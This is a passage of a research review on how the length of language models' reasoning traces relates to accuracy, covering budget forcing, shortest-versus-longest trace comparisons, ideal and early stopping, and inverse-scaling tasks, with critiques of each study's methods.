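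*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that accuracy fell steadily as budget forcing raised the average trace from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens. The extra tokens often replaced useful partial work instead of building on it. The paper also tested models that were allowed to reason for longer than they had in training. A model trained on ordinary long traces stopped improving near its training length. Improvement continued beyond the training length for models trained with Delethink, a method that divides reasoning into chunks and carries only a short part of the text from each chunk into the next. So the point at which longer reasoning stops helping depends partly on training.

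Model size may also matter. Ghosal and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, which they list as a limitation. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell steadily for the smallest distilled model and for QwQ, which has 32 billion parameters, but not for the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tested budget forcing on several model families and found that it helped only in some cases.

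Unlike a forced model, a model at a high effort setting was trained to use that setting, gets no signal that its answer is wrong, and can still stop early on an easy problem. A forced model has to continue on every problem, including those it solved in the first few hundred tokens. The fall from 87.3% to 70.3% is therefore weak evidence that high effort would harm a current model, and the rising scores of GPT-6.1 Sol are evidence against it. But those scores are averages over many tests, so they can rise even if accuracy falls on some of the tasks.

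## Long and short answers to the same question compared

When a model answers the same question several times with no control on length, the shorter answers are usually more accurate, sometimes by a wide margin. This comparison avoids the problems of forcing a model to continue, but some answers may be long because the attempt was already going badly.

### Hard questions draw long answers

The simplest way to compare lengths is to pool the answers to all the questions in a test. *U-Space* (2026) does this on four benchmarks and finds that the median wrong trace is 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one. Models write more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so a gap like this would appear even if length had no effect on accuracy.

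Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten answers per question from two small reasoning models, R1-Distill-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B. On MATH, the larger collection that MATH500 comes from, DeepScaleR's wrong answers averaged 6,106 tokens and its right answers 2,460. Among the questions that DeepScaleR got right all ten times, its answers averaged 1,691 tokens on those that R1-Distill-1.5B also always solved and 2,833 on those that it did not. Wrong answers can't explain this second difference, so DeepScaleR evidently wrote more when the question was harder.

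Training a model to reason at length does not seem to create the link between length and accuracy. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length separated right answers from wrong ones on MATH500 about equally well for models with and without such training (0.872 and 0.878, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For all eight models, length worked less well on a benchmark other than the one used to calibrate it. That makes sense if length partly reflects difficulty, because a trace that is long for one test may be ordinary for another.

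### The shortest and longest of twenty attempts

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers per question from four reasoning models and compared the shortest trace for each question with the longest and a random one. The questions came from GPQA and three sets of 30 competition problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT, another contest for high-school students. They excluded traces that had not finished within 32,768 tokens, which often repeat endlessly. Counting those as wrong would have lowered the accuracy of long traces even further.

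The table gives average tokens and accuracy on the three mathematics sets. The version of DeepSeek-R1 is a later one, from May 2025.

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 7,083 tokens, 63.4% | 12,270 tokens, 47.7% | 19,098 tokens, 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 5,791 tokens, 60.0% | 11,218 tokens, 55.5% | 19,233 tokens, 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 10,109 tokens, 71.1% | 14,685 tokens, 68.9% | 21,867 tokens, 56.7% |
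| DeepSeek-R1 | 12,750 tokens, 83.3% | 18,954 tokens, 78.2% | 24,615 tokens, 58.9% |

On mathematics, the shortest reasoning trace was 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate than a random one. Hassid and colleagues report that the longest trace was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than a random one across all the benchmarks, although the loss calculated from DeepSeek-R1's averages is slightly larger, at 19.3 points. The smallest loss was on GPQA. The gap between the shortest and longest traces reached 34.5 points for Nemotron, an Nvidia model built on Llama.

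The longest trace did worse than a random one in all 16 combinations of model and test. The shortest did better than a random one in 12 combinations and worse in four, including a loss of 5.6 points for QwQ on AIME 2025. One problem is worth 3.3 points on these tests, so the four exceptions could be chance. Still, the difference in accuracy between random and longest traces is larger than the difference between shortest and random ones.

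The models wrote longer traces for hard questions here too. R1-Distill-32B averaged 5,300 tokens on the third of the mathematics problems that were easiest for it and 15,700 on the hardest third. Within each third, its right answers were shorter than its wrong ones, but its right answers to hard problems averaged 14,400 tokens, more than the 13,700 for its wrong answers to easy ones. On the hardest third of GPQA, however, three models wrote slightly more when they were right, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the same amount either way.

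Hassid and colleagues used the result to design a method for answering questions. They start several attempts at once, stop the rest when the first three finish, and take a majority vote among those three. For all four models, this was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote that used the same number of thinking tokens.

### Accuracy can peak between short and long

Comparing only the shortest and longest answers can miss a peak in accuracy between them. Su and colleagues ranked all ten answers to each question by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank. R1-Distill-1.5B was most accurate in its second-shortest answers on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K. DeepScaleR was most accurate in its shortest answers on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K.

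The drop in accuracy after the peak is probably exaggerated in this study, because the software stopped every trace at about 8,000 tokens. Wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many of the longest traces may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from DeepSeek-R1 to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer. They sorted the reasoning traces for each problem into five bins by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length to a peak and then fell, and the average over all the problems followed the same pattern. They later found this pattern in Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b.

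They also tested multiplication, where it is easy to control the difficulty. For each size of number, DeepSeek-R1 attempted 40 pairs six times each.

| Size of the numbers | Accuracy as traces get longer |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 digits each | Always right, at any length |
| 7 to 11 digits each | Rises, peaks, then falls considerably |
| More than 12 digits each | Almost always wrong, at any length |

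*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds a similar division on other questions. Length made little difference on questions that were easy or hopeless for a model. On questions the model could sometimes solve, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of its right answers. This division is partly unavoidable, because length can only separate right answers from wrong ones if the model produces both.

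Accuracy declines with reasoning length most clearly on questions that are hard but not impossible. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models and subtracted each question's average before relating length to accuracy. Shorter traces were more accurate for most models in both mathematics and science, most consistently on the harder mathematics problems. On easier mathematics problems, some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces.

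Favoring short reasoning too strongly can reduce accuracy. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) tested rules that reject any reasoning trace above a fixed length. A limit of 10,000 to 12,000 words worked well, but accuracy collapsed as the limit fell to 5,000 and then 2,000.

### What moves the peak

In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) call the length at which accuracy peaks the "critical length". They studied it with 15 models and ten tasks that involve tracking something through a series of changes. In one task, football players swap positions during a match, and the model has to work out where one of them ends up. They could make such a task more complex by adding swaps, which requires more steps in sequence, or by adding players, which creates more possible arrangements.

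Adding steps moved the peak towards longer traces. The correlation between the number of steps and the critical length averaged about 0.8 across models. The correlation between the number of possible states, such as arrangements, and the critical length averaged only 0.23 and ranged from −0.88 to 0.84.

We would expect this if the tokens record intermediate results. A model that writes down the outcome of each swap needs more tokens for every extra swap, but naming one of ten players takes about as many tokens as naming one of five.

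Lee, Rush and Vafa also predicted the critical length for new versions of each task and kept only the answers close to it. Average accuracy rose by up to 3.8 points, depending on the model. They do not explain why accuracy falls beyond the peak. They note that a model that has reached the right final state could in theory keep restating it without becoming wrong.

Where possible, the experiments behind these curves had the model always pick the most probable token. This normally gives one answer per question, so the curves compare long and short answers to different questions. Those questions have the same number of steps and states, which removes much of the variation in difficulty but probably not all of it.

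The same problem affects a result in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Accuracy rose with the number of reasoning steps but, past a certain point, fell as the number of tokens grew. The paper attributes this to models reflecting repeatedly within a single step, which adds tokens without adding steps.

The trends for steps and tokens come from different comparisons. Ge and colleagues plotted each model's average number of steps on two competition tests against its accuracy. For tokens, they compared a model's answers to different MATH questions, with one answer per question. Better models may take more steps, and harder questions may take more tokens, so both trends could appear even if neither steps nor tokens affected accuracy.

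Ge and colleagues' traces were also unusual. Given only the question, R1-Distill-32B reflected an average of 414 times per AIME 2024 problem and solved 10% of the problems, while Hassid and colleagues measured 71.8% for the same model on the same test. Ge and colleagues always took the most probable token, which can make a reasoning model repeat itself, so many of those reflections may have been the same few sentences repeated.

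### A gap that length did not cause

Keeping the question fixed removes differences in difficulty between questions, but not differences between attempts. Suppose a model attempts one question 100 times, starting with a good approach in half of the attempts and a bad one in the other half. Attempts with a good start reach the right answer 90% of the time and those with a bad start 10% of the time, regardless of the trace's length. But attempts with a bad start are usually longer, because the model keeps searching for a solution.

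| Start of the attempt | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Good approach | 36 of 40 right (90%) | 9 of 10 right (90%) |
| Dead end | 1 of 10 right (10%) | 4 of 40 right (10%) |
| All attempts | 37 of 50 right (74%) | 13 of 50 right (26%) |

Short traces are 48 points more accurate than long ones, a bigger gap than any in Hassid and colleagues' averages. Yet length has no effect on accuracy, as the first two rows show. If the model wrote twice as much in every attempt, it would still get 50 of the 100 right. Adding a few hasty guesses, very short and mostly wrong, would make accuracy rise with length at the short end, producing the whole curve with its peak.

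Choosing a short trace would still be a good strategy in this example, because a short trace is a sign of a good start. The success of Hassid and colleagues' voting method therefore doesn't show that length lowers accuracy. Feng and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question and found that picking the shortest raised accuracy for most models. They describe this as causal evidence, but choosing between finished traces doesn't change their content.

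Su and colleagues suggest that once a short answer is right, reasoning for longer risks introducing errors. This could happen within a single trace, but they compared separate attempts at the same question, so the longer attempt may never have reached the right answer.

Marjanović and colleagues propose two explanations for the fall in accuracy, and print a trace illustrating each. DeepSeek-R1 may take a wrong path and keep trying until it gives up, as in the example. Or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it while checking, and end with a different one. Only the second is overthinking in the stricter sense. Ranking traces by length can't show how common each problem is. The first probably matters a good deal, since gpt-oss-120b shows the same peak although its traces are much shorter and lack DeepSeek-R1's repeated checking. Wang and Reid's results also support the first explanation,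 because they found almost no link between length and accuracy for most reasoning models once they compared only traces that followed the same plan.

Hassid and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-32B on the shortest of ten reasoning traces for each of 1,000 questions, and other versions on random traces or the longest ones. The version trained on the shortest traces scored 57.9% on the mathematics sets, compared with 56.3% for random traces and 56.0% for the longest. The difference is small, and it may have arisen only because more of the short traces were correct.

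A long failed attempt might also lead the model astray after it has moved on. To test this, Feng and colleagues took traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b that had ended in wrong answers and found the paths that the model had tried and abandoned. They had the model continue from just before an abandoned path and from just after it. Accuracy was 8 to 14 points higher when the model continued from before the path. For the last abandoned path in DeepSeek-R1's traces, it rose from 9.7% to 23.8%.

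They conclude that the failed text biases the reasoning that follows. It may, but they tested only traces that went on to fail. Because these traces were selected for failing, their chance of success falls on average as they go on. Going back to an earlier point should therefore raise accuracy even if abandoned paths do no harm overall. Repeating the test with traces that ended in right answers included would show how much of the gain remains.

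## How a correct answer is found and lost within one reasoning trace

Researchers have followed a model's answer through individual traces to see how often the model finds the right answer and then replaces it, because comparing separate attempts can't show this.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues had another language model divide the responses of QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 into rounds, each containing an explicit answer. On easy and medium mathematics problems, over 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer had one in the first round, which generally took up less than 60% of the response's tokens.

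That figure shows when the right answer first appeared, but not how often later rounds replaced it. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares the first answer in each trace with the final one. Reasoning after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the test, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models therefore changed slightly more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

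### Making the model answer early

Both studies used answers that the models wrote without being forced to. Cutting a trace short and forcing an answer, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023, can also reveal an answer that the model has not yet written. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), the software supplies the opening of an answer at each cut and the model completes it. The first answer collected is the one the model gives without any reasoning.

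Caldarella and colleagues treat each line of a trace as a step. They call everything up to a cut a prefix, and they call the shortest prefix that leads to the right answer the first correct prefix. The table applies the method to an invented trace for the apple problem.

| Steps kept | Last step in the prefix | Answer if stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 27 |
| 1 | 23 − 20 = 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 |
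| 3 | Wait, the 23 apples may already include the 6. | 3 |
| 4 | So only 3 are left. | 3 |

The first correct prefix has one step, because the model can add 3 and 6 while answering even though it has not written 9 yet. The trace is an example of harmful overthinking because its final answer is wrong. If it had ended after the second step, that step would have been merely verbose.

Ideal stopping means ending every trace at its first correct prefix. It rescues all the harmful traces and changes no other result, so

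$$\text{accuracy with ideal stopping} = \text{actual accuracy} + \text{share of harmful traces}$$

### How much ideal stopping could gain

Caldarella and colleagues tested five image-reasoning models on six benchmarks. Stopping the reasoning at the ideal point raised accuracy by almost 10 points on average. The gains were larger for two models on text-only questions.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | Ideal stopping |
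|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The AIME results may rest on very few problems. Qwen3's percentages are all multiples of one-twelfth and InternS1's are all multiples of one-eighteenth, which suggests samples of 12 and 18.

These gains are upper bounds because ideal stopping requires the answer key and counts a lucky guess as a solution. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question, with a new guess at each of ten cuts, will be right at least once 94% of the time but right at the last cut only 25% of the time. Real answers from neighbouring prefixes are much more alike than independent guesses, so the effect is smaller, but Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged about 125 steps, which gives many chances for a lucky answer.

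Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing can't explain their results. Among questions that a model answered correctly at some prefix of its reasoning, it ended up wrong on 11% of the multiple-choice ones and 24% of the free-form ones. Lucky guesses should be more common with multiple choice, so guessing would produce the opposite pattern. This is a good argument that the free-form losses are not mostly luck. But the two formats contain different questions, and the gains from ideal stopping were largest on harder benchmarks, so the gap may exist because the free-form questions were harder. Guessing could still account for many of the multiple-choice losses.

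Guan and colleagues reduced the role of luck by sampling 16 answers at each cut. Across six models and 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, accuracy ended 9.03 points below its highest point, and 64.3% of the tokens came after that point. They also repeated the calculation with fewer answers per cut:

| Answers per cut | Measured loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11.07 points |
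| 8 | 9.87 points |
| 12 | 9.34 points |
| 16 | 9.03 points |

The measured loss shrinks as the number of answers increases, so some of it must be noise. The four measured losses lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against one over the square root of the number of answers. Extending the line to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points.

Even perfect measurements would exaggerate the harm, because a model's chance of answering correctly fluctuates as it reasons, and the highest point is normally above the end even if continuing makes no difference on average. Guan and colleagues' comparison of stopping methods gives a rough idea of how much depends on picking the best point for each trace. Full reasoning scored 72.3%. Choosing the best cut for every trace raised this to about 81%, but choosing one token limit per question, shared by all 16 traces, raised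 it only to about 76%. A shared limit benefits less from chance peaks in single traces, but it also misses real losses that happen at different points in different traces.

### Answers gained and lost

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, counted how often answers changed from wrong to correct and from correct to wrong. They used budget forcing to hold the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to set lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The table gives some of the results on the 198 questions in GPQA.

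| Token limit | Accuracy | Right answers lost for each one gained |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| 6,000 | 52.5% | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 55.6% | 1.18 |
| 12,000 | 54.9% | 1.67 |
| 16,000 | 53.1% | 2.84 |

Accuracy peaks at 10,000 tokens and then falls by 2.5 points, or about five questions, which could be chance. The paper's ratios also need caution, because some of the AIME counts can't be right. On 60 AIME problems, Zhou, Ling and colleagues report 142 answers gained and 31 lost between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens. That would be a net gain of 111, but the most that 60 problems allow is 60.

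They also read 80 of the AIME cases in which the model lost a right answer. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, it had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, then wrote that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, it tried a different method and went wrong, and the remaining ten contained degraded text. An inserted "Wait" may have triggered some of this reconsidering, as in Zeng and colleagues' experiment with prompted revision.

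Caldarella and colleagues studied traces without such prompts. They collected 4,842 traces in which a model lost a correct answer on the image benchmarks. Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, compared the last correct prefix with the full trace and classified the main error as a visual, logical or calculation error. Calculation errors were not the most common type for any combination of model and benchmark. Visual errors reached 73.8% for one model on MathVision, and logical errors reached 70.9% for another on MathVerse.

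In one trace, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then incorrectly wrote that two were missing on the right side and changed its total to five. The later arithmetic was correct, so the false statement caused the error. This fits the content and state accounts, because the harm came from what the extra tokens recorded.

The classification probably makes some losses look more like reasoning failures than they were. The judging model had to choose one of the three types even in unclear cases, and none of them covered an earlier answer that was right by luck. "Logical error" included any change of answer without a good reason, so it would probably have included cases where a model abandoned a lucky guess.

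### Stopping without the answer key

A practical stopping rule can't depend on knowing which answers are correct. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping each trace once its answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps.

| Stop after the answer is unchanged for | Average steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 17.2 | 66.5% |
| Five steps | 8.9 | 64.3% |
| Two steps | 5.1 | 63.2% |

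The rule saved a lot of reasoning but lowered accuracy. A wrong answer can be as stable as a right one, and stopping at a wrong answer removes the chance to correct it. Caldarella and colleagues report that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule, which is hard to reconcile with their definition. Cutting the same traces shorter can't create new correct prefixes, so accuracy and the harmful share should total at most the original 76.6%, but they total 82.7%.

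Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, tested ten rules that use more sophisticated signals, such as the model's confidence or agreement between its successive answers. On mathematics and science questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 82.4% with full reasoning. Using the answer key to choose the best of several token limits for each question raised this to 89.4%. One of the ten rules matched full reasoning, and the other nine lost between 2.5 and 37.4 points. A few rules raised accuracy elsewhere, including one that added 2.5 points for a DeepSeek model on tests of factual accuracy. Most failures came from stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer.

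### A forced answer may not be the model's conclusion

The method assumes that a forced answer shows what the model has worked out so far, but asking for the answer can itself affect the result. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes that the model runs a few more forward passes while processing the prompt for an answer, so it can do some further work there. Some models also continue reasoning after the forced stop. Nguyen and colleagues searched the final answers for signs of this, such as "wait" and "hmm", and found them in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after early stops but in almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. Searching for words is a crude test, but a difference this large suggests that forcing an answer can measure different things in different models.

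Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can make a right answer look lost when the model would go on to recover it. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026), the researchers took 90 points where a small DeepSeek model had the right answer to a mathematics problem and inserted a sentence that announced an error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. When they made the model answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false correction.

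### Continuing from the same point

Zhou, Rong and Lin point out that the decision to stop depends on two probabilities at the same point in a trace:

$$\text{gain from stopping} = P(\text{the answer now is right}) - P(\text{the final answer will be right})$$

A single trace shows only one possible ending, so the researchers sampled others. They forced the 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer every 512 tokens and took the first point within 2,048 tokens where its answer was correct. This gave 379 points on MATH500, chosen without looking at how the original traces ended. They then generated four new continuations from each point.

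Continuing the reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points, and the losses came mainly from a few problems. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended in a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the right one, compared with 98.0% at the other points.

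This is the strongest evidence here that further reasoning can lose a correct answer, because the researchers selected traces regardless of whether they had failed. The loss is small, though, and when the current answer is wrong, continuing can only help. On a separate set of traces, ideal stopping produced two more right answers for each of two models, raising accuracy by 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 points for a larger one.

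The number of losses found also depended on how often the researchers checked. In 240 traces, they found five harmful ones when they forced an answer every 512 or 1,024 tokens, and seven when they forced one every 256. These counts are small, but more frequent checks should catch more brief or lucky successes, and Caldarella and colleagues checked after every line.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compares continuing from a prefix of a trace with starting again, holding the total number of tokens fixed. It finds that most apparent turning points within traces are effects of the token budget.

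Another apparent loss can arise when researchers average only over unfinished traces. Suppose four traces are still running and three of them have the right answer. Two of the three then finish. One right and one wrong trace remain, so accuracy among unfinished traces falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou, Rong and Lin separate this effect from real changes:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{change in the same traces' answers} + \text{change in which traces remain}$$

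For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but the removal of finished traces, which were more often right, lowered the average by 16.8 points. The same two opposing effects appeared in all six models tested. The removal of finished traces may partly explain why, in Caldarella and colleagues' data, the probability of still being correct dropped to about 0.2 roughly 100 steps after the first correct prefix, since few easy questions produce traces that long. It can't explain drops in accuracy under budget forcing, where every question stays in the average.

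Zhou, Rong and Lin tested only mathematics, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and losses may be larger on other subjects. Nguyen and colleagues found that after gpt-oss-20b gave a correct answer at one stopping point, its answers at later points in the same trace were wrong 3.6% of the time on MATH500 and 13.3% on GPQA. Some of those reversals are noise from sampling a single answer. To separate real losses from noise, Nguyen and colleagues sampled eight answers at each of several random points in traces from five benchmarks, not including GPQA. Drops in accuracy between earlier and later points were on average about 1.2 percentage points larger than noise would produce. The largest difference was 3.55 percentage points, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

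## Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

When a small model kept reasoning after correctly answering ordinary mathematics problems, it lost only a few points of accuracy on average. Other researchers have built tasks where they expected longer reasoning to do more harm. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models from four developers on such tasks and found some much larger losses. They call it "inverse scaling" when longer reasoning lowers performance.

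### Setting a budget or leaving the length alone

In their controlled setup, Gema and colleagues prompted the model with a budget of up to 16,384 tokens, a phrase such as "think harder", and an instruction to use every token. For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high effort settings instead. With the other models, they could also turn reasoning off. Models followed the budgets only loosely, but larger budgets produced longer reasoning traces.

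In the natural setup, the researchers simply prompted the model to analyse the problem step by step. They sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank. Su and colleagues had used a similar method with ten answers per question.

The controlled setup gives better evidence about cause and effect. The researchers chose the budget, so if accuracy falls as the budget grows, something about the larger budget caused the fall. In the natural setup, an answer may be long because the attempt was already going badly.

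But the controlled prompt may change more than length, because telling a model to spend thousands of tokens on a trivial question could suggest that the question has a catch. The researchers therefore also tried a "cautioned" prompt, which gave the same kind of budget but told the model it didn't need to use it all.

### Counting an apple and an orange

The simplest task gives the model two things, such as an apple and an orange, then adds one to five distractors and asks how many things it has. The answer is always 2. In one question, a friend adds a riddle about a 61% probability that the fruits are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. In another, the friend runs the Python code `math.factorial(3) // math.gcd(8, 12)` and says it is related to the fruits, but its result, 1, is irrelevant to the question.

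Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without reasoning. As its reasoning budget grew, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with mathematical distractors and to about 80% with code distractors. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also got worse in both versions. Opus 4's accuracy also fell at natural length and with the cautioned prompt, though the cautioned prompt reduced the drop on the code version. Because accuracy fell under all three prompts, the instruction to use every token can't be the whole explanation.

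DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the most. On questions with five mathematical distractors, when the model chose its own reasoning length, it got 70% right in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. It showed no such fall when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Much of the 40-point gap may therefore come from attempts in which the distractors had already confused the model and it wrote more as a result.

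OpenAI's o3 did better on the code version at higher effort, regardless of the number of distractors. It started from a lower accuracy, though, and Opus 4 was still more accurate than o3 even after Opus 4's accuracy fell. With mathematical distractors, o3 was nearly perfect at every effort setting. Gema and colleagues note that it also wrote shorter traces on these questions than Opus 4 or DeepSeek-R1, which may partly explain why its accuracy was stable.

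In the reasoning traces the researchers read, models often started with the distractors, considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and answered incorrectly. Their reasoning seemed aimed at using every piece of information in the prompt. That approach is sensible for most exam questions, where the numbers are usually relevant, but here more tokens give a model more chances to work the irrelevant 61% into its answer.

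### Puzzles that look familiar

A second explanation is that models recognise a famous problem and solve that instead of the question they were given. To test this, the researchers wrote trivial questions that look like well-known paradoxes. In one, there is a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Google DeepMind had put a question like this on a recruitment page to catch applicants who used language models.

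Models often named the paradox first, then applied the complicated solution they had learned for it. Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate as their reasoning budgets grew. Adding distractors tended to make models more accurate, especially o3. Gema and colleagues suggest this is because the distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

This is a good explanation of why o3 gets such easy questions wrong, but it may not explain any effect of length. At natural length, o3's accuracy on these questions stayed fairly stable as its answers got longer. A model can recognise the birthday paradox in its first sentence, so a short trace may go wrong in the same way as a long one.

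### Predicting grades from the wrong features

The next task uses a public dataset about students. The model has to predict a student's grade, between 0 and 10, from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. The researchers tested the model on 500 students, first with no examples in the prompt and then with 8 or 16 examples of other students and their grades.

Without examples, four of the nine models made larger errors as their budgets grew: Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-32B improved, and the other four showed no clear trend.

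The table shows how each feature correlates with the students' real grades, in the second column, and with the grades that Opus 4 predicted, in the other columns. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Feature | Real grades | No reasoning | Smallest budget | Largest budget | Largest budget, 16 examples |
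|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of study | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Stress | 0.58 | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.16 | 0.66 |
| Hours of sleep | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Real grade | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

As Opus 4 reasoned more, it relied less on study time and more on the reasonable belief that students do well if they sleep a lot and aren't stressed. But among these students, the more stressed ones had higher grades, and sleep made little difference.

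Most of the change came with the first reasoning tokens. The correlation between predicted and real grades fell from 0.30 without reasoning to 0.20 at the smallest reasoning budget and 0.15 at the next, then hardly changed with thousands more tokens. So Opus 4's accuracy fell mainly because it reasoned at all, which led it to the wrong theory, rather than because it reasoned for longer.

With worked examples, all nine models made smaller errors, and for all except o3-mini the errors no longer grew with longer reasoning. The traces suggest that models looked for the most similar students among the examples and based their predictions on those students' grades. With 16 examples, the correlation between Opus 4's predictions and the real grades was 0.64 without reasoning and 0.62 at the largest reasoning budget.

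Telling the models what to look for did not work as well. In the published version of the paper, Gema and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that study hours are often the strongest predictor of academic results. The hint is accurate for the dataset, but every model they tested except Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B still got worse with more reasoning. According to the researchers, models relied too heavily on the hint and neglected everything else. Unlike a general statement about study hours, an example shows how several features combine in a real student.

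### Logic-grid puzzles

The last of the main tasks consists of 200 logic puzzles. In one, five people stand in a row, and each has a different name, favourite food and so on. One clue is that the skiing fan stands directly to the left of the hot-chocolate drinker. The model has to work out where a particular person stands.

Unlike the counting questions, these puzzles need real reasoning. The researchers estimate that each square of the grid takes about 100 tokens to fill in, so an $n \times n$ grid needs roughly $100n^2$ tokens if the model makes no false starts. That is about 2,500 tokens for the smallest grids (5 × 5) and 6,400 for the largest (8 × 8). Models could use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens, so they had enough to finish.

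At natural length, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. With a set budget, none of them showed a clear fall, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini improved. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 the improvement was uneven, with a dip at medium lengths. (The paper's main text also describes a sharp fall for DeepSeek-R1 with set budgets, but its table and appendix class that result as unclear.)

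Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose how long to reason. In their reading of the traces, models worked through the clues systematically in the shortest answers, but in the longest they tried many arrangements and kept doubting earlier deductions. The researchers suggest that an explicit budget may discourage such overthinking.

The extra length may simply be a result of errors, because an early mistake in a logic puzzle leads to contradictions that take more writing to resolve. This would also explain why asking Opus 4 for more reasoning raised its accuracy on the same puzzles. It doesn't explain why o3-mini and o4-mini got worse as the budget grew under the cautioned prompt, which made using the full budget optional.

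### The two setups often disagree

The table counts how many of the nine models clearly got worse or better with longer reasoning. Under the paper's criteria, the change in accuracy had to be larger than 2% and the confidence intervals could not overlap. Results for the remaining models were flat or unclear.

| Task | Set budget: worse | Set budget: better | Natural length: worse | Natural length: better |
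|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Counting, code distractors | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logic grids | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 21 | 0 |

When models were given a set reasoning budget, larger budgets raised accuracy as often as they lowered it, even though most of these tasks were designed to make longer reasoning fail. When models reasoned at their natural length, accuracy fell with longer reasoning in 21 cases and rose in none. Only eight of those 21 falls also appeared with a set budget, and in seven others the same model improved on the same task when given a larger budget.

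If longer reasoning caused most of the drops in accuracy at natural length, we would expect more of them to appear in both setups. The clearest cases of real harm are therefore the drops that appear in both setups, such as those of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on both counting tasks.

### Tasks built to cause failure

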